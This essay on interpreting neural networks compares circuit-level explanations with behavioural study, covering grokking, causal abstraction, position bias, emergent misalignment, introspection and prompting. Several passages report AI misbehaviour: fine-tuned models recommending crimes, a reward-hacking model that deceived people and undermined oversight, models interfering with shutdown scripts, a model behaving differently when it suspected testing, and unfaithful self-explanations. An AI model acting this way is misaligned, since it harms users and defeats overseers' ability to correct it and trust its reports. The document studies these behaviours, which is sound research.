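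The bridge principles for the network's inputs and outputs were easy to get because the researchers decided which input would stand for 10 and which output would stand for 1. Nagel allowed bridge principles that rest on a decision, though such a decision did not help with the smell of coffee. The bridge principles for the activations in between, such as that a certain pattern stands for 300 degrees, were factual claims that Nanda and colleagues had to test.

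They also measured how much the network's performance on the training pairs depended on the five key waves at each stage of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising. The circuit for adding angles then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. Someone who had seen only the network's answers might have concluded that it learned to add all at once.

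*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports a prediction that came out of this research. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a circuit that has learned the general rule. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, and the training method penalises large weights. Training therefore favours the general rule when there are many pairs and memorising when there are very few. They predicted that a network that had already learned to add would go back to memorising if they kept training it on too few pairs, and it did. A reductionist can fairly claim that people deduced this regularity in behaviour from facts about circuits before they observed it.

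But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. According to the review, researchers usually work out such measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not all networks that learn the task add angles in this way. They trained networks on a 59-hour clock. Some had a component called attention, which uses the inputs to set how much each one counts. This lets a network multiply one input by another, as the formulas for adding angles require. In other networks, the researchers fixed the attention so that it could not do this.

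They concluded that the networks with fixed attention used a different method, which they called the pizza. These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. The point halfway between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does every other pair whose midpoint lies on the line through these two points. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

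This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first sum is 8 and the second is 10. In general the scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clock:}\quad & \cos(w(a+b-c))\\
\text{pizza:}\quad & \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \times \cos(w(a+b-c))
\end{aligned}
$$

The extra factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, which are close together, but 0.26 for 10 and 3. A pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a much higher score for 6 + 7 than for 10 + 3, while a clock network should give it the same score in both cases. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. That circle alone gave the right answer for 33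 per cent of pairs, but three circles together reached 91 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

The scores are outputs, so part of this evidence is behavioural. It resembles the evidence from Cummins's multiplying machines, which gave the same answers but took different amounts of time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who study the insides of networks have made too little use of behavioural evidence. They recommend looking for unusual failures and other behaviour that distinguishes one algorithm from another.

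In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, although they look like a good example of multiple realization, with two mechanisms for the same capacity. They compare this algorithm to an old method for finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. On their account, each neuron similarly responds to a group of answers near one another on its circle. Neurons with other circles respond to other groups, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

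The abstract account predicts that the number of circles should grow very slowly as the clock gets bigger, with each doubling of the clock adding about the same number. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both clock networks and pizza networks, for clocks of many sizes. This finding supports the account better than a shared description of the two methods would on its own. As with Bechtel and Mundale's argument, we might worry that any two methods look alike if we describe them vaguely enough.

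Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there were two circuits. They examined one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to its neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a filled disc, as averaging two points would, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found the clock and pizza designs almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

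If the newer accounts are right, part of the best-known explanation of a trained network is wrong, even though it passed its tests. Those tests are still good evidence that the network places numbers on a few circles and scores answers by the cosine formula, and the newer accounts keep both claims. The tests are weaker evidence about how the network gets from two separate points to their sum. The rule for adding hours follows from either account, so deriving a law correctly does not guarantee that every step in the explanation of the circuit is correct.

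### Three variables and a swap

The dispute over clocks and pizzas was about whether different networks use different algorithms. A harder problem is that several algorithms may seem to fit the same network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues from the same year showing that many algorithms can be aligned with one network.

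The usual test of whether an algorithm fits a network is causal abstraction. The algorithm fits if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. A natural algorithm for this has three variables besides its inputs:

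- $B_1$: whether the first pair match.
- $B_2$: whether the second pair match.
- $C$: whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same, which is the answer.

Now take a network in which the four pictures are the numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$, and two of the neurons have the activations

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero if the first pair match, and one of them is positive if the pair differ. We can therefore propose the bridge principle that $B_1$ is "match" when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal.

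To test it, we show the network a first pair that differ, 1 and 0, and a second pair that match, 1 and 1. The correct answer is "no". Then we run the network on another input whose first pair match, copy the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from that run, and put them into the original run. In the algorithm, this amounts to switching $B_1$ to "match", which changes $C$ to "yes". If the network also changes its answer to "yes", although its inputs are the same as before, it has passed one test. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such swaps always give matching results:

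$$\text{translate}(\text{network after a change}) = \text{algorithm after the matching change}$$

This is a stricter test than checking that a pattern of activity correlates with a mental state, because a correlate need not be a cause. An office thermometer's reading may rise with the number of people in the room, for example, but heating the thermometer won't bring more people in.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not find separate groups of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$, but they did find a match when they allowed the variables to be combinations of activations. Suppose one variable is the sum of two activations and the other is their difference. If the activations are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. To raise the sum to 6 without changing the difference, we have to change both activations,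 to 4 and 2. Such translations are called linear because they only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results.

More complicated translations raise doubts. A system might have one part that registers whether the first pair match and another that works out the final answer directly from all four pictures. No part registers whether the second pair match, but we could infer this from the two parts together, because if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. With this translation, Geiger and colleagues can convert the system into the three-variable algorithm. But the part that registers the first pair has no effect on the answer. To make the system act as if the first pair matched, we would have to rewire the other part to look only at the second pair. It is therefore doubtful that such a system compares the pairs one at a time.

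### A translation for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any translation between algorithm and network, the test of causal abstraction is nearly worthless, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different patterns of activity in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern that would lead to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

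Roughly, the trick is to build the answers into the translation. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so we can look up which input produced a pattern and label the pattern with the value the algorithm would give to $B_1$. When we swap that value for another, the translation has to turn the new combination of values back into a pattern of activity. The unrestricted definition lets us choose a pattern that makes the network give the output we want. The algorithm then seems to describe the network, although the match comes from how we chose the translation. This is much like the "Tran" trick that Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to block.

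The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, and finding it could require complete knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether a computer could learn one from examples, using the task with two pairs and a small three-layer network. With linear translations, the three-variable algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the last, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With more flexible translations, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. It even passed more than 80 per cent of the swap tests on an untrained network with random weights.

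The researchers found the same with language models that had between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom found a coin, and Tom gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a flexible translation, this algorithm fit models with random weights perfectly, even though such models do not work out who received the coin. The researchers could also align it with the smallest models, which never learned the task.

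In the task with pairs, an algorithm that simply carried the first picture forward passed only about half of the tests, even with the flexible translations. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were still not flexible enough.

### Which translations to allow

A derivation of behaviour from circuits therefore needs a limit on its bridge principles, and researchers should choose that limit before they look for a match. They usually allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this choice some support. In the largest language model, the linear fit improved during training along with the model's performance on the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end. The most flexible translation fitted almost perfectly from the start, so researchers could not use it to tell when the model had learned the task.

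But nobody has shown that networks must store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that Róbert Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use the direction of a pattern to store which symbol appeared, and the pattern's size to store the symbol's position. A strictly linear search would miss this. The same could happen in animals. The invented lobster's circuit works when $xy = 12$, and no one would reject that bridge principle just because it involves multiplication. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that a search with strict limits may miss real structure, while one with loose limits finds structure everywhere.

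A practical safeguard is to try the same kind of translation on a network with random weights. If it fits just as well there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Testing a translation on new examples is also sensible but is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues already scored theirs on examples held out of training. Nagel's requirement that bridge principles have evidence of their own therefore matters in practice. Bishop and Nasuto's objection that mappings depend on an observer also looks stronger here than it did for the nerves of the arm, since an observer who can choose any mapping can find almost any algorithm.

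The simplicity of the algorithm matters too. Suppose that a network answers correctly except for one pair of different pictures, which it treats as matching. An algorithm that included this mistake would fit the network perfectly, while the simple three-variable algorithm would not. Geiger and colleagues note that we might still prefer the simple one, because it lets us say that the network has made an error, and because simpler algorithms may predict better. Psychologists make a similar choice when they keep a hedged law and explain its exceptions separately.

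Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true description. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the only correct level. By the same reasoning, the clock, the pizza and the abstract algorithm could all be useful descriptions. This reasoning helps less with Sutter and colleagues' result, because an algorithm that also fits a network with random weights does not describe the trained network at any level.

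Neuroscientists have the same problem and less evidence. According to Geiger and colleagues, they also commonly use linear translations to match brain recordings to models, but they can rarely make the swaps that would test the match. If the wrong algorithm can pass a swap test on a network where researchers can change anything, a good match with recordings alone should persuade us even less.

### Beyond small networks

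Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures applied only to small networks on one task. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described grokking as the controlled setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also limit their conclusions to modular addition.

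Even there, some simple questions remain unanswered. A network with one layer and fixed inputs uses about half as many circles as the clock has hours. If it can adjust how it represents the numbers, or has more layers, it uses only a few. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but do not know why it happens, or how many neurons each circle needs.

Larger networks add further difficulties. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network has more things to represent than neurons. A circuit for one task may therefore share its neurons with many others. Researchers have nevertheless found linear translations for some variables in language models, including variables used in arithmetic, recalling facts and judging whether a text is positive or negative. These results suggest that parts of the method work in larger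 networks, but finding one variable is far from enough to derive what a model will say.

Apart from the network's size, the work was also easier because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule for adding hours before they looked inside the network, and mathematicians had long ago worked out the formulas that explain it. Nobody has a rule like that for most of what a language model does. If a researcher suspects that a model tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, she has to find out whether it does, with whom and about what, before she can look for the circuit responsible.

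## Studying artificial systems through their behaviour and reports

A researcher can experiment on a language model without looking at its weights by changing the prompt, the text she gives it, and seeing how the answer changes. Researchers discovered two much-studied regularities in language models by observing their behaviour, and only later looked inside the models for causes. An account of a model's internals can add an explanation, a means of control, or a prediction that nobody would have made from the behaviour.

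### The middle of a long text

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question along with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly about 76 per cent of the time when the document came first, 63 per cent when it came last, and 54 per cent when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time.

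The likely cause is how these models combine information. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every token draw information from itself and other tokens, in shares that add up to 1. Most language models use causal masking, which limits each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens.

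Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that this rule favours the start of a text. The table uses an example text of three tokens, in which each token draws equally on every token available to it. It gives the share of each original token in what the last token ends up with.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
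| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The first token's share grows because by the second layer the other tokens already contain some of it, so drawing on them brings in more of the first. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers, if the weights stay within certain bounds, this share approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of what the text means.

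Many models also favour nearby tokens. If each step back multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m}$, then after $t$ layers the most influential token is about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

steps back. With $m = 1$, that is about 6 tokens back after 10 layers and 12 after 20. A deeper network therefore looks further back, even though every layer favours what is near.

The theorem predicts too much, because large models do not in fact attend only to the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the mismatch to something the proof left out. In a real model, each layer adds its result to what the token already held instead of replacing it. They represent this by

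$$\text{new} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{old} + \lambda\,\text{attention}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of attention in that layer. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 in the three-token example, the shares after three layers are 0.19, 0.16 and 0.65. The middle token now has the smallest share.

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured $\lambda$ in each layer of real models, calculated how much each position should influence the next word, and compared the result with the measured influence. They expressed the error as the average distance the influence would have to move for the calculated and measured profiles to match, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of models and texts, the error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs. For some models, their calculation ignored the content of the text. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory correctly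 predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

This comes close to deriving a behavioural law from the parts, but Liu's law is about correct answers and the theory is about influence. To derive the law from the theory, we also need a bridge principle that a model uses information less reliably when the tokens containing it have less influence. This principle is plausible, but Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

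Wu and colleagues found evidence that the architecture is only part of the cause. They trained small attention-only networks to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a target. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists, deeper networks were more accurate at the beginning, but accuracy did not dip in the middle. The dip appeared when the match in training was always first or last. The attention mechanism may therefore produce Liu's law only with a certain kind of training text.

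### Insecure code and bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger regularity in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, answered with code that contained security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team found such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

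Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they fine-tuned the model on nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the bad conduct disappeared. This is close to Mill's Method of Difference, since only the code's apparent purpose changed. The comparison showed that the code alone did not cause the bad conduct, and it did not require examining the model's weights.

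Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things.

They then compared the model's activations before and after this training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each pattern of activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. These items are called features, and their list had 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it runs. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 features that had become more active on questions that might elicit bad conduct, steered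 the model with each, and kept the ten that affected its conduct most.

They named the strongest one "toxic persona" because the texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model behave badly, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model does too. This explains why the behaviour generalizes, which the behavioural experiments alone did not explain.

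The name "toxic persona" is itself a bridge principle, because it links a direction in the model's activations to what that direction represents. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" for both. Wang and colleagues could measure the direction, but they inferred what it represented from the texts that activated it and the answers the model gave when they steered it. Williams and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder can divide the same activations into more or fewer features, depending on the researcher's choices.

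The toxic persona feature could also help predict bad conduct. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Bad conduct appeared in their tests when 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, or 75 per cent of the code. But the feature was already clearly more active in models trained on only 5 per cent bad examples. They suggest using it as an early warning.

The toxic persona feature was more active in the models with 5 per cent bad data, although they scored zero for bad conduct. The feature may have detected something the tests missed, or it may have raised a false alarm. Another result favours the first possibility. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the main test and had a more active toxic persona feature, and wider tests showed that it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. The researchers still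 needed those wider tests to know that the feature had detected a real problem.

The internal account was useful for controlling the behaviour, but not essential. Wang and colleagues also trained the insecure-code model on a further 120 examples of secure code, a method that requires no knowledge of features, and its rate of bad conduct fell to 0.1 per cent.

### A character already in the model

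If Wang and colleagues are right that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already has, researchers should be able to find those characters before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for them in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences lay in largely the same few directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

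Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. Bad conduct fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced bad conduct in up to 45.4 per cent of answers, and larger additions produced higher rates.

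The study's logic and limits resemble those of the experiments that raised and lowered CREB in mice. When Nadaf removed the directions during training, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so he may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the bad conduct. The study also covers only one model, and Nadaf found the directions by describing a speaker in ordinary psychological words.

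Internal measurements did not always match behaviour. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on Betley's two sets of code, the first adjustment to the weights favoured bad answers slightly more for the insecure code than for the same code framed as teaching material. The finished models did not show this difference. Those trained on the insecure code misbehaved in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers, and those trained on the teaching version in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so a prediction based on the first adjustment would have got the order wrong.

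The psychological description may also apply to other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the effect in four models, at rates between about 17 and 35 per cent. In all four, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. Each model has its own activations, so researchers had to find the features again in each one. The description "it has started to play a bad character" guided their search, as Shepard's curve would guide a study of an unfamiliar animal.

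Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how badly a model would later answer particular questions. Their abstract describes this as a potential signal, but it is the sort of prediction a reductionist wants, because it uses the model's internal activity and is made before the behaviour occurs.

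Other proposed internal signs have been less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the bad conduct, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. This apparent resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the safe answers, which had been much longer than the risky ones, similar to them in length. They could then misalign the model again. They had also looked for sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in the later ones, so the sign did not consistently track the conduct.

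An ordinary behavioural control showed that the model's "resistance" was partly an effect of long answers, much as Burke and colleagues checked whether their mice were merely thirstier. Without that control, researchers could have looked for an internal explanation of the "resistance" without knowing that answer length was partly responsible.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Language models can also describe their own thinking when asked, but the description may not match the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding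 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The model described addition the way people do in the text it learned from. Its description gives a correct way to add the numbers, but the researchers did not find that the network had used that method.

Mill replied to Comte that people can recall their reasoning just afterwards, but asking the model afterwards did not reveal how it had done the addition. One possible reason is that training rewards the model for explaining addition well, and a good explanation need not describe the model's own computation.

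Studies of other models also find methods unlike the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, much as in the clock account of the small networks.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) studies how language models add by examining their mistakes. The models write an answer from left to right, so they must predict any carry before they reach the digits that cause it. According to the paper, four models behave as if they look only one digit ahead. When adding 147 and 255, such a model would choose the first digit of the answer by checking whether the middle digits, 4 and 5, produce a carry. They add up to 9, so it would predict no carry and write 3. But the final digits,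 7 and 5, add up to 12, which carries into the tens and then the hundreds, so the correct answer is 402.

The models' errors cluster in sums of this kind. Anyone who worked from right to left would have no special trouble with the first digit, so these errors are better evidence of the method than a fluent description would be. The researchers also looked for a circuit, but they already knew from the errors what sort to expect.

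People give mistaken accounts too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Psychologists learned to distinguish what someone noticed from what she thinks caused her choice, but they did not conclude that people can never report their thoughts.

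Language models also write out their reasoning before answering. Each word depends on the earlier ones, so this writing can be part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, its reasoning sometimes mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona". This fits what they found inside GPT-4o, though that is a different model.

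### Planted concepts

To check whether a self-report is true, researchers need to know the internal state independently of the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey did this by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for a comparison, such as the same text in lower case. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed a planted thought.

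When Lindsey planted the concept of capital letters in Claude Opus 4.1, the model sometimes said at once that it had noticed something, and described it as related to loudness or shouting. It could not have worked this out from its earlier answers, because it had not yet written anything about the concept. Planting the concept would make words such as "loud" more likely, but this does not explain why the model also said that it had noticed something. Lindsey also checked that planting a concept did not just make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

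At the best strength and in the best layer, the model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and it hardly ever claimed to notice a thought when there was none. The chance that a positive report is true also depends on how common the reported state is. Suppose the model gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of conversations without a planted concept, which is an invented figure. If Lindsey plants a concept in 100 of 200 conversations, the model will report 20 of them and raise one false alarm, so 20 of its 21 positive reports will be true. If only 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a planted concept, it will still make 20 true reports but raise 999 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its positive reports will be true. In both cases, the lack of a report is weak evidence that no concept was planted, since the model misses 80 of every 100 planted concepts.

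In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's own side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a real memory would, although the intention it reported had come from Lindsey.

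The results of Anthropic's arithmetic study and the planting experiments are compatible. The arithmetic study tested whether a model could report the method behind an answer, while the planting experiments mainly tested whether it could report the presence of an unusual concept. A model may be able to report the concept but not the method, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could say which stockings they preferred but not why. Self-reports are therefore usable evidence only for the kinds of state for which researchers have checked their accuracy. To find the causes of a model's answers, researchers would do better to change the prompt or the activations and observe the effect.

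### Where to start

The current dispute over method is about where to begin and what counts as success. Hardly anyone involved thinks researchers should study only behaviour or only circuits.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should start with large-scale patterns. They regard neural networks as complex systems whose important regularities come from a vast number of interacting parts, like the weather, which meteorologists study without following single molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress a model with billions of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and complain that years of work on small parts have produced little of practical use. They prefer what they call a top-down approach, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty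 and uses them to monitor and steer the model.

This approach still reads and alters activations, so it does not amount to Mill's direct study. The persona directions are a good example of what it can find. Nadaf started with the psychological difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one, and needed no account of single neurons. Circuits may still be useful despite this success with large patterns. Wang and colleagues think researchers may have to study them to understand how the persona features work together to produce behaviour.

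Williams and colleagues think that no level of description is the only correct one, and they reject the charge that circuit research is reductionist. They answer that charge, but not the complaint about the research's results.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the practical case for internal research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and a deceptive model could behave well during tests. He hoped that researchers could eventually give a model something like a brain scan and find such problems even when its behaviour looked fine. If that worked, it would be a strong reason to study a model's internals. But a scan needs bridge principles that link internal patterns to psychological states, and researchers can only check that a pattern indicates deception by using models they have caught deceiving someone or have made deceptive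 on purpose.

In late 2025 Neel Nanda, who had led the research on the clock network, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network. They proposed to choose problems that matter for safety, judge methods by measurable progress on those problems, and try the simplest method first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. They would turn to more elaborate internal methods when the simple ones failed.

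In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting as a science of behaviour. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, which means searching for whatever wording works best without asking why. A prompting experiment tests a claim that could turn out false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's answers to mathematical problems. Using Marr's levels, they say prompting is best for showing what a model can do and why it might have learned to, while research on its internals is best for showing how the parts carry it out. Both can be used to study the level in between, the model's algorithms.

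Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. Someone who had mastered the general rule would do equally well with any shift. By varying the shift, the researchers learned something about the source of the model's ability.

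Critics object that prompts are brittle, since a trivial change in wording can greatly alter an answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is informative because it reveals what the model responds to. They are right if researchers deliberately vary trivial details of the prompt. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect to an interesting cause when a trivial detail produced it, as nearly happened with the long financial answers.

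Holtzman and Tan also say that research on models' internals has so far largely confirmed what people already suspected. The persona features are a partial exception. Betley's results showed that apparent intent mattered, but they did not single out sarcasm, which appeared in several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues kept.

A case from 2025 shows how much researchers can learn by changing a prompt. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished their task. Many people took this for a desire to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that it was trying to resolve a conflict between two instructions. When they added a clear statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the interference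 stopped. If the model had been protecting itself, the clarification should have made less difference.

Prompting is less reliable when the model suspects it is in an experiment. Holtzman and Tan list freedom from observer effects among the advantages of language models over people, but Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed directions in its activations linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.
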